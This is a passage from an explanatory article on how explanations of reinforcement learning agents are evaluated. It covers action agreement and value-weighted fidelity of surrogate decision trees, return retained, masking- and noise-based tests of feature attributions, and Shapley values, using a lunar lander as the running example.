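# How explanations of reinforcement learning agents are evaluated: tests against the policy, experiments with people, and task outcomes

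## What is being explained and what a metric can measure

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation. It has produced agents that play Go and StarCraft II and control robots, and developers also use it to train language models (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025, *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*). Most of these agents store what they have learned in a neural network, and people can't understand a decision by inspecting the network's weights. Explainable reinforcement learning tries to make such agents understandable to people. The field has many methods, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers.

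Whether the explanations are good is a separate problem. An explanation can misdescribe the agent, or describe it correctly without improving the reader's understanding of it. Even a reader who understands the explanation may not work any better with the agent.

### A lander with four commands

One example is the Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander*, a standard practice problem for learning agents in which a simulated spacecraft starts at the top of the screen with a random push and has to land on a pad. At every step the agent receives the *state*, here eight numbers: the craft's horizontal and vertical position, its two velocities, its angle, its speed of rotation, and whether each of its two legs touches the ground. The agent then picks one of four *actions*: do nothing, or fire the left, main, or right engine.

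After each action, the simulation returns a new state and a *reward*, a number that scores the step. The reward rises as the craft nears the pad and slows, and falls as it tilts. Each frame of firing the main engine subtracts 0.3 points, and each frame of firing a side engine subtracts 0.03. Ground contact adds 10 points per leg, a safe landing adds 100, and a crash subtracts 100. One attempt is an *episode*, and an episode with at least 200 points counts as a solution.

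The *policy*, written π, is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. For the lander it turns eight numbers into one of four commands, or into a probability for each command. The *return* is the total reward that the policy collects over an episode. Researchers often discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the return from step t onward is

G = r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

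Training looks for a policy with the highest expected return.

Many explanations also rely on the *action value* Q(s,a), the return to expect if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Action values show why a command that loses points right away can still be a good choice. Suppose the craft is falling fast, γ is 0.99, and firing the main engine for one frame now determines whether the craft lands or crashes 100 steps later. Firing loses 0.3 points immediately, but landing instead of crashing is worth 200 points, which discounting reduces to about 73 (200 × 0.99¹⁰⁰), so firing still has by far the higher Q. In practice the agent has only a learned estimate of Q, and errors in that estimate carry over to any explanation built on it.

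### Why classifiers are easier to test

Much of the practice of testing explanations comes from work on classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, such as photographs into cats and dogs. A classifier's test set gives the right answer for each input. Reinforcement learning lacks such labelled pairs, as Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, point out. Nobody has a list of the right command for every state of the lander, and in many states two commands may be about equally good. An experimenter who wants to know whether an explanation helps people spot the agent's mistakes must first work out which actions were mistakes. (Labels do not settle everything for classifiers either: they give the right answer, but not the reason a particular network arrived at it.)

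Delayed effects also make an agent's actions harder to explain. Training optimises the total reward over an episode, so the agent may fire a side engine because of where the craft will be fifty steps later. An explanation that lists only the inputs behind that action omits this reason. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) note in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that agents commonly take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal. A researcher who reads a separate explanation for each one may still miss the overall plan.

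A policy also determines which states the agent visits. A lander that tips left early spends the rest of the episode in states that an upright lander never visits, whereas a classifier's answers don't change the photographs in its test set. Any score that averages over states therefore depends on which policy's flights supplied them. A simple copy of the policy might match the original on nearly all the states in the original's flights, but make one error when it flies alone and drift into states where the two have not been compared. Milani, Topin and colleagues, in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), warn of this problem in copies trained by imitation, which learn only from the states in the example runs.

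According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026), recent frameworks for systematically evaluating explanations still mainly suit those that score input features in static supervised learning, the setting in which classifiers are trained. Saulières suspects that classifier research has also influenced the methods for explaining agents. Explanations of classifiers usually cover one decision or the entire model, and Saulières counted 176 works that explain a policy as a whole, 90 that explain a single action and only 13 that explain a sequence of actions.

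### The explanations that researchers test

A *feature attribution* scores each part of the input by its influence on the agent's action or value estimate. For the lander, it might give vertical speed a high score and leg contact a score near zero. When the input is an image, the scores usually form a saliency map, a picture that highlights the influential regions. One method computes the scores by blurring one small area at a time and measuring how much the policy's output changes.

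A *surrogate policy* is a simpler copy of the policy, offered as an explanation. It is often a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions about speed, height and angle that ends in a command. VIPER, a well-known method, trains such trees to imitate the network and concentrates on critical states, where the worst available action would reduce expected return the most.

*Reward decomposition* splits the reward into named parts before training and learns a separate action value for each part, so that Q(s,a) is the sum of the parts Q_c(s,a). The Farama Foundation's *MO-Lunar-Lander*, a variant of the same simulation, has four parts: landing or crashing, shaping (step-by-step guidance during descent), main-engine fuel and side-engine fuel. A chart of the four values for each command would show a reader that the agent fires an engine despite the fuel penalty because firing has a higher predicted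 value for landing safely.

A *summary of behaviour* is a small selection of moments from the agent's episodes, typically short video clips. The HIGHLIGHTS method ranks states by the gap between the best and the worst action value, max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a), and selects varied clips. A summary of the lander would probably show the last seconds above the pad and skip the uneventful part of the fall.

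A *counterfactual* describes what would have to differ for the agent to act differently. For example, if the craft had tilted a little less, the agent would have left the side engine off. Some methods search for the smallest such change to the state. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes others that compare the action values of the chosen and rejected commands.

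A *written statement of intent* describes what the agent is about to do and why. Gyevnar and Towers give the example of a game in which a soldier controlled by the agent tells a human player that it will cross a bridge because a skeleton is approaching from the south. Some systems fill in templates, while others learn from people's explanations to write free text. Milani and colleagues caution that such statements can be plausible but invalid, in which case they raise trust in the agent without justifying it.

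Explanations of reinforcement learning agents include pictures, trees, charts, videos and sentences. The share of states on which a decision tree agrees with the policy is easy to compute, but this metric can't be applied to a video clip, which contains no predictions. This variety is one reason the field has many metrics but few that apply to every method.

### Three families of metrics

Model-centric metrics test whether an explanation is true of a particular agent by comparing it with that agent's policy. *Fidelity* is how closely the explanation matches what the policy does and what its actions depend on. *Completeness* is how much of the behaviour the explanation accounts for, and *stability* is how little it changes when the input changes slightly. These tests need no participants, so a researcher can run them on thousands of states. But a decision tree with ten thousand branches could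 match the lander's policy perfectly and still be useless to any reader.

User-centric metrics measure what people predict, decide and trust after seeing the explanation. After studying the tree, a participant might predict the agent's command in a new state or decide whether to let the agent land. Participants may also rate their own trust or understanding, but this *self-report* is weaker evidence than a measured choice. Even a high share of correct predictions needs a baseline for comparison, because people can often guess what a sensible lander would do. Gyevnar and Towers therefore recommend that every study include a condition without an explanation.

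Task-centric metrics record what happens when people work with the agent, such as the score, the delay, how often someone overrides the agent, and how many faults someone repairs. These metrics are the closest to the reason people want explanations, but they also make the effect of an explanation hardest to isolate, since a good pilot with a good autopilot may land safely without reading the explanation at all.

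Qing and colleagues sort the same measures differently, into subjective and objective assessment. Subjective assessment covers everything that rests on human feedback: users' predictions, users' confidence, and "descriptiveness", meaning that a paper's authors show an example and describe what it reveals. Objective assessment covers fidelity, robustness (which is close to stability), and the agent's return. They include the return to check that making an agent explainable has not worsened its performance. Return measures the agent alone, so it cannot replace a measure of the result people and agent achieve together.

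*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) presents an older scheme that sorts evaluations by who takes part and how real the task is. In *application-grounded* evaluation, people, normally domain experts, do the real task or part of it. *Human-grounded* evaluation uses simplified tasks that laypeople can do, such as predicting a model's output from an explanation. *Functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no people and uses a formal proxy for quality. The three levels correspond only loosely to task-centric, user-centric and model-centric metrics, as some of the lander examples show.

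| What the researcher measures | Family | Qing and colleagues | Doshi-Velez and Kim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of states in which a decision tree gives the agent's command | Model-centric | Objective | Functionally-grounded |
| Share of the agent's commands that volunteers predict correctly | User-centric | Subjective | Human-grounded |
| Volunteers' ratings of their own trust | User-centric | Subjective | Human-grounded |
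| Points that volunteers and agent score together in the simulation | Task-centric | No entry | Human-grounded |
| Faults that engineers repair in a real landing controller | Task-centric | No entry | Application-grounded |

The prediction test is the most likely to confuse someone reading several papers, because they classify it differently. Qing and colleagues call it subjective because it involves people. Gyevnar and Towers, who call for more objective metrics in studies with people, count it as objective because the experimenter observes a right or wrong answer instead of asking for an opinion. Both usages are coherent, but a claim that an explanation did well on "objective metrics" could mean either that it was tested without people or that people used it successfully.

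Among other schemes, Cheng and colleagues separate qualitative from quantitative evaluation, and Gyevnar and Towers separate debugging, before or after an agent goes into use, from teaming, while it is in use. In *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) classify tests by the definition of understanding each one relies on. In their view, understanding means feeling that one understands in satisfaction ratings, having a simpler model that gives similar results in fidelity measures, and being able to predict the output in prediction tests. They propose a repair test, where understanding a mechanism means being able to fix it. The planned test does not fit neatly into the 2017 levels because it has a practical task and a measured outcome, but a language model would do the repairs instead of a human participant.

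### How often researchers consult people

Every available count finds that few papers on explainable reinforcement learning include user studies. Towers and colleagues report that a 2024 survey by Milani's group found them in 16 of 74 papers (22%). The newest count, by Saulières, found them in 55 of 238 (23%). The agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it looks, because Saulières collected papers partly from earlier surveys, including the one by Milani's group. Saulières's collection also stops at 2024, so it cannot show whether practice has changed since.

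Evaluation looks no better in explainability research as a whole. *Position* (2026), which argues that the field should put foundations ahead of ad hoc methods, reports user studies in only 11% of the papers it surveyed, while 56% claimed to test faithfulness, another name for fidelity. The survey used a language model to process the literature. It also left out human-computer interaction venues, where user studies are more common, so the true share is probably higher than 11%. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) cites a separate review of 381 papers, of which only 5% explicitly focused on deeper evaluation of the methods.

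Doshi-Velez and Kim accept tests without people when a method is immature or when experiments on people would be unethical. But they consider such tests most appropriate after experiments with people have shown that the kind of model in question is understandable. Fewer than one in four papers in this field includes a user study, so there is little such evidence. Comparisons between methods are just as rare. Saulières found that 55 of the same 238 papers compared their explanations with those of another method. Even if no paper did both, 128 of the 238, more than half, included neither a user study nor such a comparison.

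## Comparing a simplified copy of the policy with the original

The usual measure of a surrogate policy's fidelity is *action agreement*, the share of sampled states in which the surrogate π̂ chooses the same action as the agent's policy π:

F = (number of sampled states in which π̂(s) = π(s)) / (number of sampled states)

If a decision tree and the lander's network give the same command in 930 of 1,000 states, F is 93%. When actions are continuous, such as the force on a robot's joint, two policies almost never match exactly, so researchers use the mean squared difference between their actions instead.

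F is an average over states, so it depends on which states the researcher samples. It also gives every disagreement the same weight, whether the wrong command wastes a little fuel or destroys the craft.

### Whose states go into the sample

The easiest states to collect are those in the agent's own episodes. These represent the situations the agent encounters, but a good lander almost never tips over, so they include hardly any steep tilts. A researcher can instead draw states uniformly across the full range of every input. This sample includes steep tilts, but also combinations of inputs that cannot occur or that the agent never encountered in training, where its choices may be arbitrary. A researcher can also let the surrogate fly and record which command the agent would have given at each state the surrogate reaches.

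*Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models* (Engelhardt, Oedingen and colleagues, 2023) compared these three sources of training data on seven standard control tasks. The trees were oblique, meaning that one question could combine several inputs, such as height and vertical speed. The levels of questions needed to solve each task added up to 37 with the agent's states, 35 with states from the uniform box and 18 with the tree's own states. On *Lunar Lander*, a tree needed only two levels when trained on states from the box or from its own flights, but at least ten when trained on the agent's states.

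A task in which the agent balances a pendulum upright suggests why. Trees that learned only from the agent's near-perfect episodes had no examples of a pendulum far from balance, and they chose wrong actions in those states. A researcher who computed F on near-perfect episodes would still get a high score for such a tree, because the sample would contain none of the states in which it fails.

### How small errors compound

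Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give limits on how much a surrogate can lose by drifting away from the states the agent visits. Suppose an episode has T steps, the surrogate can lose at most one point per step, and it errs with probability ε in states from the agent's episodes. It could make its first error at any of the T steps. After that error it may be in unfamiliar states, where ε does not measure its error rate, and in the worst case it loses a point on every remaining step. The extra loss can therefore reach about T × ε × T, or T²ε.

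With 99% agreement and 100 steps, T²ε is 100 points, which is everything the surrogate could lose. An agreement of 99% on the agent's states thus guarantees nothing about an episode of this length. (If errors were independent, about 63% of such episodes would contain at least one.)

The limit is lower when ε is measured on the states the surrogate itself reaches. The surrogate then scores at most uTε below the agent, where u is the most that a single wrong action can lower the score if the agent takes over immediately afterwards. If the agent can recover from any single mistake with a loss of at most three points, an error rate of 1% over 100 steps lowers the score by at most three points. But the agent can't recover from some mistakes. A lander that cuts its main engine just above the ground will crash even if the agent takes over immediately. In such tasks u can be as large as T, which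 makes the limit quadratic in T again. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) contains a proof that no algorithm can avoid this quadratic growth in the worst case, even if it can ask the expert for the right action during training.

Ross and colleagues' training method, DAgger, collects states in this way. The surrogate first learns from the agent's episodes. The surrogate then acts, and the agent labels every state the surrogate reaches with the action the agent would have taken there. The surrogate learns again from all the data collected so far. After several rounds, the researcher keeps the version that does best in validation.

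Small errors also compound in recent experiments. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) extracted rules from agents with continuous actions in nine control tasks and ran each set of rules for 1,000 episodes. Rules with a smaller action error did not always collect more reward. In one task, the agent balances two linked poles on a cart, and small deviations in force can topple them. Cubist, a rival rule learner, had very uneven returns on this task, although its action errors were generally the closest to ORCAID's.

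### Weighting errors by their cost

Suppose a researcher compares two surrogates on 100 visited states. A wrong action loses 0.01 points in each of the 90 harmless states and 10 points in each of the 10 critical ones. Surrogate A errs only in 5 critical states, while surrogate B errs only in 15 harmless ones.

| | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in critical states | 5 | 0 |
| Errors in harmless states | 0 | 15 |
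| Action agreement F | 95% | 85% |
| Mean loss per state | 5 × 10 / 100 = 0.5 | 15 × 0.01 / 100 = 0.0015 |

Surrogate A has the higher agreement and more than 300 times the loss. To detect this, a measure has to include the price of each disagreement, which the agent's action values supply. The *value-weighted loss* of a surrogate in state s is

ℓ(s) = Q(s, π(s)) − Q(s, π̂(s))

This measure is zero wherever the two policies agree. Elsewhere it is the return the agent would lose by taking the surrogate's action once and then following its own policy again.

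The idea comes from *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018), which introduced VIPER. The paper proves that this loss, summed over an episode in which the surrogate acts, equals on average the agent's return minus the surrogate's. In the proof, V(s) stands for Q(s, π(s)), the return the agent expects from state s. The value of an action is the immediate reward plus the value of the next state, so the average loss at step t is V(s(t)) − r(t) − V(s(t+1)). When we add up the steps, the value of each next state cancels against the first term of the following step, leaving V(s(0)), the agent's expected return from the start, minus the rewards the surrogate collected. This version assumes a fixed number of steps and no discounting. If the 100 states in the example made up an episode in which the surrogate acted, A's return would be 50 points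 below the agent's, and B's would be 0.15 points below.

Standard algorithms for growing decision trees count right and wrong answers, so they can't minimise ℓ directly. VIPER therefore gives each state a weight,

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s,a),

the loss from the worst available action. It collects states as DAgger does, resamples them with probability proportional to w(s), so that critical states appear more often, and grows an ordinary tree on the result. The weight overstates some errors, because it charges every wrong action as if it were the worst one.

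A researcher can also use these weights to score a finished surrogate, by computing the share of the total weight in states where the policies agree. In the example, the weights add up to 100.9. Surrogate A's weighted agreement is about 50% and B's is 99.9%, which reverses their ranking by F.

Bastani and colleagues use the example of a corridor to show that, of two surrogates, the one that agrees with the agent more often can earn less reward. The largest reward lies down a side passage near the left end, and a slightly smaller one lies at the right end. The agent walks left and turns into the passage. A surrogate that always walks left agrees with the agent everywhere except at the turning, but it walks past the passage and earns nothing. A surrogate that always walks right disagrees with the agent almost everywhere but earns nearly as much as the agent does.

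In their experiments, weighting also produced much smaller trees. VIPER needed 769 nodes to reach a perfect score in the video game Pong, while DAgger without weights needed 7,967. Later results are less favourable to weighting. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, found that on Pong, trees of a given size scored about the same with and without weighting. They suggest several reasons, including poor estimates of Q and their own use of oblique trees. In *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (2021), the best settings found for VIPER included weighting on two of four tasks and omitted it on the other two.

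These results show that the weights are only as good as the estimates of Q. They concern weighting as a training technique and don't undermine the argument that some errors are worse than others. For agents without action values, VIPER instead uses the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to each action. That number reflects how strongly the policy prefers an action, which may differ from the action's value.

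### Agreement and return side by side

A researcher can avoid estimating Q by running the surrogate on the task and measuring its return. *Return retained* is the surrogate's average return divided by the agent's. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) reports return retained and action agreement for three kinds of surrogate, three training algorithms and three environments.

The environments were *Lunar Lander* and two Atari games, MsPacman with 9 actions and RoadRunner with 18. The training algorithms were DQN, which learns action values and picks the action with the highest value, and PPO and A2C, which adjust the policy's action probabilities directly. Qian and colleagues ran the trained agents for 1,000 episodes per environment, recorded every visited state with the agent's action, and fitted the surrogates to all these pairs. The inputs were the usual eight physical quantities for the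 lander and 16 numbers that a neural network computes from the screen for the games. Those 16 numbers have no names, so a reader can't tell from a rule about "feature 13" what on the screen matters, even if the rule is accurate.

The three surrogates were a decision tree, a logistic regression and a linear regression. The logistic regression has one equation per action and picks the action with the highest probability. The linear regression has a single equation, whose output is rounded to the nearest action number.

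| Environment and algorithm | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| MsPacman, PPO | about 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| MsPacman, DQN | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | about 0% |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |
| Lunar Lander, PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| Lunar Lander, A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
| Lunar Lander, DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1471.0% |

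*Share of the agent's return that each surrogate retained.*

Linear regression fails because it treats the action numbers as quantities, but they are only labels. In the lander, 1 stands for the left engine, 2 for the main engine and 3 for the right engine. If a state resembles some in which the agent fires the left engine and others in which it fires the right, the equation may give 2, the main engine, which the agent fires in neither group.

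The DQN lander is the clearest case in which the copy that agrees more often with the agent earns less return. The tree agrees with the agent on 78.0% of states but earns 45.6% of the agent's return, while logistic regression agrees on 73.0% and earns 198.4%. By Bastani and colleagues' result, some of the tree's disagreements must greatly reduce return, and some of logistic regression's must improve on the agent.

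Qian and colleagues print trees with at most three levels so that readers can follow them, but the scores are for the full trees. The reported agreement and return are therefore not evidence about the printed trees, and a fair test of an explanation would score the version that people receive.

The table has no rows for A2C in MsPacman or RoadRunner because each agent took only one action, action 8 in all 173,506 recorded states of MsPacman and action 4 in all 278,159 of RoadRunner. The tree for each agent is a single leaf. Any surrogate that always outputs the agent's one action agrees with it perfectly and keeps the full return, so Qian and colleagues rightly treat these cases as uninformative.

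Milder versions of this problem are easier to miss. If an agent fires its main engine in 70% of states, a surrogate that always fires the main engine agrees with it 70% of the time without describing when the agent does anything else. A score of 73% would therefore be poor. Researchers should report how often the agent takes its most common action alongside F, or compute agreement separately for each action and average the results.

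### Return as the primary measure

Qian and colleagues conclude from the DQN lander that return should be the primary measure and agreement a secondary diagnostic. This is sound advice for replacing the agent with a simpler controller, but much less convincing for explaining the agent. A surrogate that scores twice the agent's return is a different policy, and a reader who studied its equations would learn how a better lander flies without learning about the weaknesses that hold the real agent back.

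Which surrogate has the better return depends on whether "better" means higher or closer to the agent's. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues state that the ratio of the two returns should be close to 1. Both surrogates of the DQN lander fail by that standard, but the tree, at 45.6%, is closer to the target than logistic regression, at 198.4%. The tree also has the higher agreement, so the two measures appear to conflict only if a surrogate is rewarded for beating the agent.

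Surrogates that outperform their agents are not rare. Kohler and colleagues found that programs made from trees with as few as 16 nodes could beat the neural networks they imitated on simple control tasks and three Atari games. Engelhardt and colleagues saw the same effect and offer a likely cause. In a task where a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the networks had needlessly intricate boundaries between actions. A shallow tree can't reproduce that detail, so it leaves out some of the network's mistakes. In the version of the task with continuous actions, shallow trees had the best returns, and returns fell gradually towards the agent's level as the trees got deeper and copied it more closely. Engelhardt and colleagues nevertheless use return to measure fidelity in the regions that matter for the task, which is hard to reconcile with their explanation that shallow trees do better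 because they leave out some of the network's mistakes.

Some methods choose among candidate surrogates by reward. According to *Towards Mixed Optimization for Reinforcement Learning with Program Synthesis* (2018), PIRL keeps a family of programs consistent with the agent's behaviour and outputs the one with the highest reward. Engelhardt and colleagues' iterative method also returns the tree with the highest reward. When several candidates imitate the agent about equally well, this rule favours the one that corrects the agent's mistakes.

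Even when the ratio is close to 1, the surrogate may behave differently from the agent. In Bastani and colleagues' corridor, the surrogate that always walks right earns nearly the same return as the agent but behaves almost nothing like it. Two landers could likewise score 220 points each, one by dropping fast and braking late and the other by descending slowly. A similar return is therefore only weak evidence that the surrogate describes the agent correctly, although a much higher or lower return is strong evidence that it does not.

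The value-weighted loss doesn't solve this problem, because its total over the surrogate's own episode is the difference in return. When the surrogate picks a better action than the agent, ℓ is negative, and these gains can cancel out errors that reduce return elsewhere. Weighted agreement avoids the cancellation because it counts every departure from the agent's action as an error, even an improvement. When the surrogate serves as an explanation, weighted agreement is a better primary measure than return, provided that the estimates of Q are reasonable and the sample includes the surrogate's own states.

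Percentages of return also need care because reward scales have no natural zero. If an agent scores 50 points and its surrogate scores 99, the surrogate's return is 198% of the agent's. Adding 100 points to every episode would lower this to 133% without changing how either policy behaves. Qian and colleagues count the DQN lander among their weaker agents, and a low return in the denominator makes any difference look large. Absolute returns, reported alongside the return of a policy that acts at random, would be easier to interpret.

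### Scoring rules and sentences

A written explanation doesn't output actions, so Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, turn the sentences into rules to which these measures can be applied. They tested the approach on three standard tasks (the lander, a cart that balances a pole, and the car on the hill) and on a simulated mobile network in which agents tilt the antennas.

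The system built by Terra and colleagues first records about 10,000 steps of the agent's behaviour and replaces each number with a level such as "low" or "high". For each action, it groups similar states, keeps the most frequent combinations of levels and fills in a template to produce a statement, for example that the agent tilts an antenna up when signal quality is low and interference is below medium. A language model translates the user's question into a database query but does not write the explanation. Terra and colleagues also tried having three language models write the explanations, but the models left out some of the information.

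To score the text, they convert each condition back into a rule. A rule's weight is the share of recorded states meeting its condition in which the agent took the rule's action. In a new state, the system chooses the action with the largest total weight. If no condition applies, it uses the nearest one, and the share of such states is a coverage metric. The researchers compare the rules' actions with the recorded ones and report accuracy, which is the same as F. They also report recall and F1, which show whether the rules miss rare actions. Finally, they use the rules to perform the task.

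On the hill-climbing task, rules with two levels per input had 87.9% accuracy but 62.7% recall, so they did poorly on some actions despite the high overall agreement. With five levels, accuracy and recall both rose to 91.6%. The average return barely changed, from −69.7 to −68.8. A return of −100 means failure, so the rules completed the task in some episodes.

The rules did badly at balancing the pole and landing the craft. In the first round of tests, with two levels per input, the pole-balancing rules matched the agent in 73.2% of states on average but reached only 17.4% of the highest score recorded for that task. For the lander, accuracy was 41.4% and the average return was negative. Terra and colleagues attribute the failures to a few wrong actions in critical states, the same problem that VIPER's weights address. They also note that the rules only imitate past data and can't express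 very complex behaviour.

In the antenna task, all the rules earned total rewards fairly close to the agent's 11.08, but the rules with higher agreement earned less. The comparison includes an older method, Autonomous Policy Explanation (APE), which allows only two levels per input.

| Source of the rules | Action agreement | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| APE, two levels | 72.0% | 10.54 |
| New method, two levels | 70.4% | 10.88 |
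| New method, six levels | 78.9% | 9.94 |
| New method, six levels, adjusted to raise F1 | 80.2% | 10.10 |

The two-level rules from the new method are the best choice for replacing the agent, because they keep 98% of its reward. The adjusted six-level rules are better for learning what the agent does, and Terra and colleagues also recommend six levels for a representative explanation. The differences in reward are small, so the exact ranking may be partly due to chance.

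All these scores measure the sentences together with the procedure that turns them into actions. A person who reads that the agent tilts an antenna up under any of about twenty conditions won't add up weights, or calculate the nearest condition when none fits. The rules' accuracy is therefore better evidence that the text contains the right information than that a reader could predict the agent's next action from it.

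## Masking and altering inputs to test feature attributions

Researchers can test a feature attribution by changing the agent's inputs. They can't run it beside the agent and count matching actions, as they can with a decision tree, because it consists only of scores for the inputs. If the lander fires its main engine because of its descent speed, changing the speed should change the action, while changing an input with a low score should make little difference. Cheng and colleagues describe both checks as common practice for measuring fidelity in the field.

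### Four metrics

*XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies this logic in four metrics. Two mask inputs, replacing them with a fixed reference value, here zero, and the other two add a small amount of random noise. In each pair, one metric alters the K inputs that the attribution ranks highest and the other alters the K it ranks lowest.

| Metric | What the researcher alters | What the researcher measures | Good score |
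|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | Masks the K most important inputs | Share of states in which the agent's action stays the same | Low |
| AUM | Masks the K least important inputs | Share of states in which the agent's action stays the same | High |
| PGI | Adds noise to the K most important inputs | Average change in the network's output | High |
| PGU | Adds noise to the K least important inputs | Average change in the network's output | Low |

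PGI and PGU are both averages of |f(x) − f(x′)|, where f(x) is the network's output for the chosen action in state x, and x′ is the state after noise is added.

Suppose a simplified lander has two inputs, descent speed and tilt, and fires its main engine when 3 × speed + tilt exceeds 2. At a speed of 0.7 and a tilt of 0.3, the sum is 2.4 and the engine fires. Masking the speed lowers the sum to 0.3, so the engine stays off. Masking the tilt lowers it only to 2.1, so the engine still fires. With K = 1, an attribution that ranks speed first gets perfect scores in this state, an AIM of 0 and an AUM of 1. One that ranks tilt first gets an AIM of 1 and an AUM of 0. Adding noise also supports ranking speed first here, because noise that shifts an input by 0.1 on average changes the sum by 0.3 when added to speed and by 0.1 when added to tilt.

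The scores depend on K, and no value of K is obviously right. Xiong and colleagues therefore compute each metric for every K and take the area under the curve, which amounts to an average over K. This prevents a researcher from picking the K that gives the best score, but it also gives credit for correctly ordering low-ranked inputs, which few readers would look at. At the largest possible K, the researcher masks every input, so every attribution gets the same result.

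### When masking and noise disagree

Xiong and colleagues trained agents in six environments and compared seven attribution methods. They tested all seven in the four environments whose states are lists of numbers, and five in the Atari games Breakout and Pong, whose states are images. The lists range from four numbers in Cart Pole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole, to 520 in a commercial basketball game.

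DeepSHAP, GradientSHAP and integrated gradients use the network's gradients, which measure how strongly its output responds to each input. Perturbation saliency, SARFA and TabularLIME alter the inputs and measure the effect. The seventh method, Xiong and colleagues' TabularSHAP, fits a large set of decision trees to the agent's recorded states and actions, then calculates how much each input contributes to the trees' output.

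| Cart Pole | AIM (low is good) | AUM (high is good) | PGI (high is good) | PGU (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.134 | 0.960 | 0.452 | 0.522 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.260 | 0.837 | 0.654 | 0.311 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.268 | 0.827 | 0.655 | 0.312 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.377 | 0.740 | 0.651 | 0.324 |
| Perturbation saliency | 0.556 | 0.574 | 0.411 | 0.569 |
| SARFA | 0.602 | 0.558 | 0.503 | 0.569 |
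| TabularLIME | 0.613 | 0.564 | 0.646 | 0.329 |

A random ranking would on average give equal AIM and AUM, and equal PGI and PGU. TabularSHAP is the best method by masking, but it does worse than chance on the noise test, because noise in its important inputs changes the output less than noise in its unimportant ones. TabularLIME does better than chance on the noise test, with a PGI almost twice its PGU, but masking its important inputs preserves the action more often than masking its unimportant ones. A researcher who used only AIM and AUM would therefore recommend TabularSHAP and reject TabularLIME, while one who used only PGI and PGU would do the opposite.

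The simplified lander shows how this can happen without a mistake in either test. Suppose the craft falls slowly but tilts heavily, with a speed of 0.1 and a tilt of 2.2. The sum is 2.5 and the engine fires. Masking the tilt brings the sum below the threshold and switches the engine off, but masking the speed does not, so tilt is the more important input under masking. Speed is still the more important input under noise, because the sum is three times as sensitive to speed as to tilt.

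The two pairs of metrics also measure different outputs. AIM and AUM, which mask inputs, change only if the agent's action changes. In Cart Pole the network estimates action values, so PGI and PGU, which add noise to inputs, can change even when the action does not. An input that raises the values of pushing left and pushing right equally would look important under PGI and PGU but irrelevant under AIM and AUM.

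Xiong and colleagues blame TabularSHAP's weak noise scores on the uncertainty that noise introduces, and argue that perturbation lacks a solid theoretical basis. But TabularLIME and the gradient methods did well on the same test, which weakens this argument. A likelier cause is that TabularSHAP explains the trees rather than the network. The trees learn which action the agent took, but not the values the network gave the actions, and PGI measures changes in those values.

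There are other reasons for caution about TabularSHAP's lead. Its developers also designed AIM and AUM and ran the comparison. They ranked each method's inputs in two ways, by score and by the size of the score regardless of sign, and reported the better result. For SARFA and perturbation saliency, which produce only positive scores, the two rankings are identical, so these methods had one attempt where others had two. The lead is nevertheless large in places. In the game Flappy Bird, where the agent does nothing about ten times as often as it flaps, TabularSHAP was the only one of the seven with a lower AIM than AUM. (The benchmark also measures stability and computing time.)

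### States the agent never meets

The main objection to masking is that it can create states the agent never meets. If the agent's craft tilts heavily only when it falls fast, masking the speed produces a craft that is heavily tilted but hovering. The agent's choice in such a state may be arbitrary, as it may be in states drawn uniformly from the full range of inputs, and reveal little about why it acted in the real state. Qian and colleagues give this reason for avoiding simple masking in their own attributions.

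Masking with zero also gives the agent a particular value rather than removing the input. A speed of zero, for example, means the lander has stopped falling. If an agent leaves its side engines off because the craft is upright, masking the tilt with zero changes nothing, because the tilt is already zero. Under AIM, the most important input would then count as irrelevant.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, replace the mask with an average over real states. To hide an input, they average the agent's action probabilities over the visited states that match the state being explained on the visible inputs, weighting each state by how often the agent visits it. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), they prove that no other rule using only the visible inputs comes closer to the agent's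 action probabilities, measured by mean squared error. They also consider a special placeholder for "unknown", but an agent that never saw the placeholder in training has not learned what it means. Retraining the agent on fewer inputs would produce a different policy from the one being explained.

Their attribution is the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's payoff among its members. Here the members are the n inputs, and v(C) is the probability of the agent's action when only the inputs in the set C are visible. The Shapley value of input i is

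φ(i) = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C with i) − v(C) ],

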